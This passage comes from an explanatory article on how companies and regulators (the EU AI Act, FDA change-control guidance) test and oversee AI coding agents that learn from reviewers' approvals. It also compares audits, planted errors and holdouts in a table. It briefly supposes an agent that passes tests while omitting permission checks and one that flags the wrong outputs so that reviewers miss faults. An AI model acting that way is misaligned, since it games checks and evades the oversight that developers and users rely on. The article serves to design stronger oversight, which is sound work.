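These methods protect a test set from the people who consult it, but they can't correct wrong answers in it. If a company builds its tests from code that developers committed, as Cursor appears to, and nobody checked those answers, an agent that omits permission checks may score equally well on the development tasks and the held-out ones. Thresholdout would then find that the two scores agree, which would not reveal the missing checks. The guarantees also apply only to the kind of work the test tasks came from, so the set becomes less useful as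 customers ask for different things.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops directly, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An ordinary coding assistant probably falls outside this category. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such loops with suitable measures.

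The article does not prescribe random audits or a held-out test. How it applies to reviewers' decisions is also debatable. An agent's outputs influence its later inputs through reviewers' approvals, as in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but it is less clear whether those outputs count as "biased" when the fault is a missing permission check.

Article 14 requires human oversight. By Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, and override or disregard the system's output, among other things. They object that such frameworks seldom consider whether people can realistically do this for every decision. The planted-error experiments suggest that people's ability to reject an output is a poor guide to how often they will reject a bad one.

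Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. For most high-risk systems already on the market by then, the rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly. If such a system is retrained every day, whether the rules apply could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

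Providers of high-risk systems will also have to monitor them after release. Recital 155 of the Act, as reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, describes this monitoring as a way to deal sooner with risks from systems that continue to learn. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan, but must instead publish guidance by 2 September 2027.

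FDA's guidance is more specific about tests. It allows a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to a device's AI and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a text from December 2024. The FDA Group's newsletter describes the update as removing references to Biden-era AI policy.

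In the December 2024 text, FDA says that test data should be independent of the development data, should generally come from different sites, and should be inaccessible to the model's developers. If a manufacturer plans to reuse test data, FDA asks how it will avoid learning too much about them. Manufacturers should set the criteria for passing in advance. They should also compare each new version with both the original and the previous one, so that small losses are less likely to build up unnoticed.

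If a change fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. This resembles the procedure in MacDermott's calculation, where a developer discards a model that fails instead of training it to pass. FDA also asks whether there is a plan to return devices to an earlier version.

When the answers used to test a model may be wrong, for example because doctors supplied them, the FDA asks whether those errors are independent of the model's errors or tend to coincide with them. A company that trains a coding agent on its developers' decisions and then tests it against code they committed should expect the errors to coincide.

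The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes FDA's guidance as nonbinding, although FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. No comparable reviewer examines how a software company tests its coding agent.

### Checks that fail together

Using several checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. The table shows how each design copes with three problems.

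| Check | Developers are tired | Agent flags the wrong outputs | Nobody in the company recognises the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Works if auditors are alert | Works | Fails |
| Separate reviewers | Works if they are alert | Fails if they read only flagged outputs | Fails |
| Planted errors | Works | Works if some are in unflagged outputs | Fails, since nobody plants the fault |
| Delayed outcomes | Works | Works | Works only after visible harm |
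| Reusable holdout | Works | Works if the tasks include such outputs | Fails if staff supplied the answers |

The case in the last column is the most dangerous, because four of the five checks can fail at once and the results will still agree with one another. A company could easily mistake this agreement for evidence that its agent is safe.

Two auditors can largely agree and still miss many of the same faults, as a method for counting animals shows. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then estimate the population from the share of the next catch that has marks. To apply this method to code, two auditors examine the same changes separately. If one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 · 30 / 24 = 50. The estimate is correct if each auditor's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But if there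 are really 100 faults, including 50 that neither auditor can recognise, the two lists will be the same as before and the estimate will still be 50. A third auditor with the same training would not reveal the other 50.

A company is more likely to find flaws its developers miss if its checks draw on different knowledge. It could hire an outside security firm to attack the finished program, or use an analysis tool that looks for every database query without a permission check. Neither depends on what the company's own developers notice, though each will also miss some flaws.

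Delayed outcomes can also reveal blind spots that the other checks share. When a customer reports a serious fault, the company can look up which checks the faulty change had passed. If an auditor and a separate reviewer both approved it and the test set contained nothing like it, the company can add faults of that kind to the planted errors and the test set, and choose an auditor who knows how to look for them.
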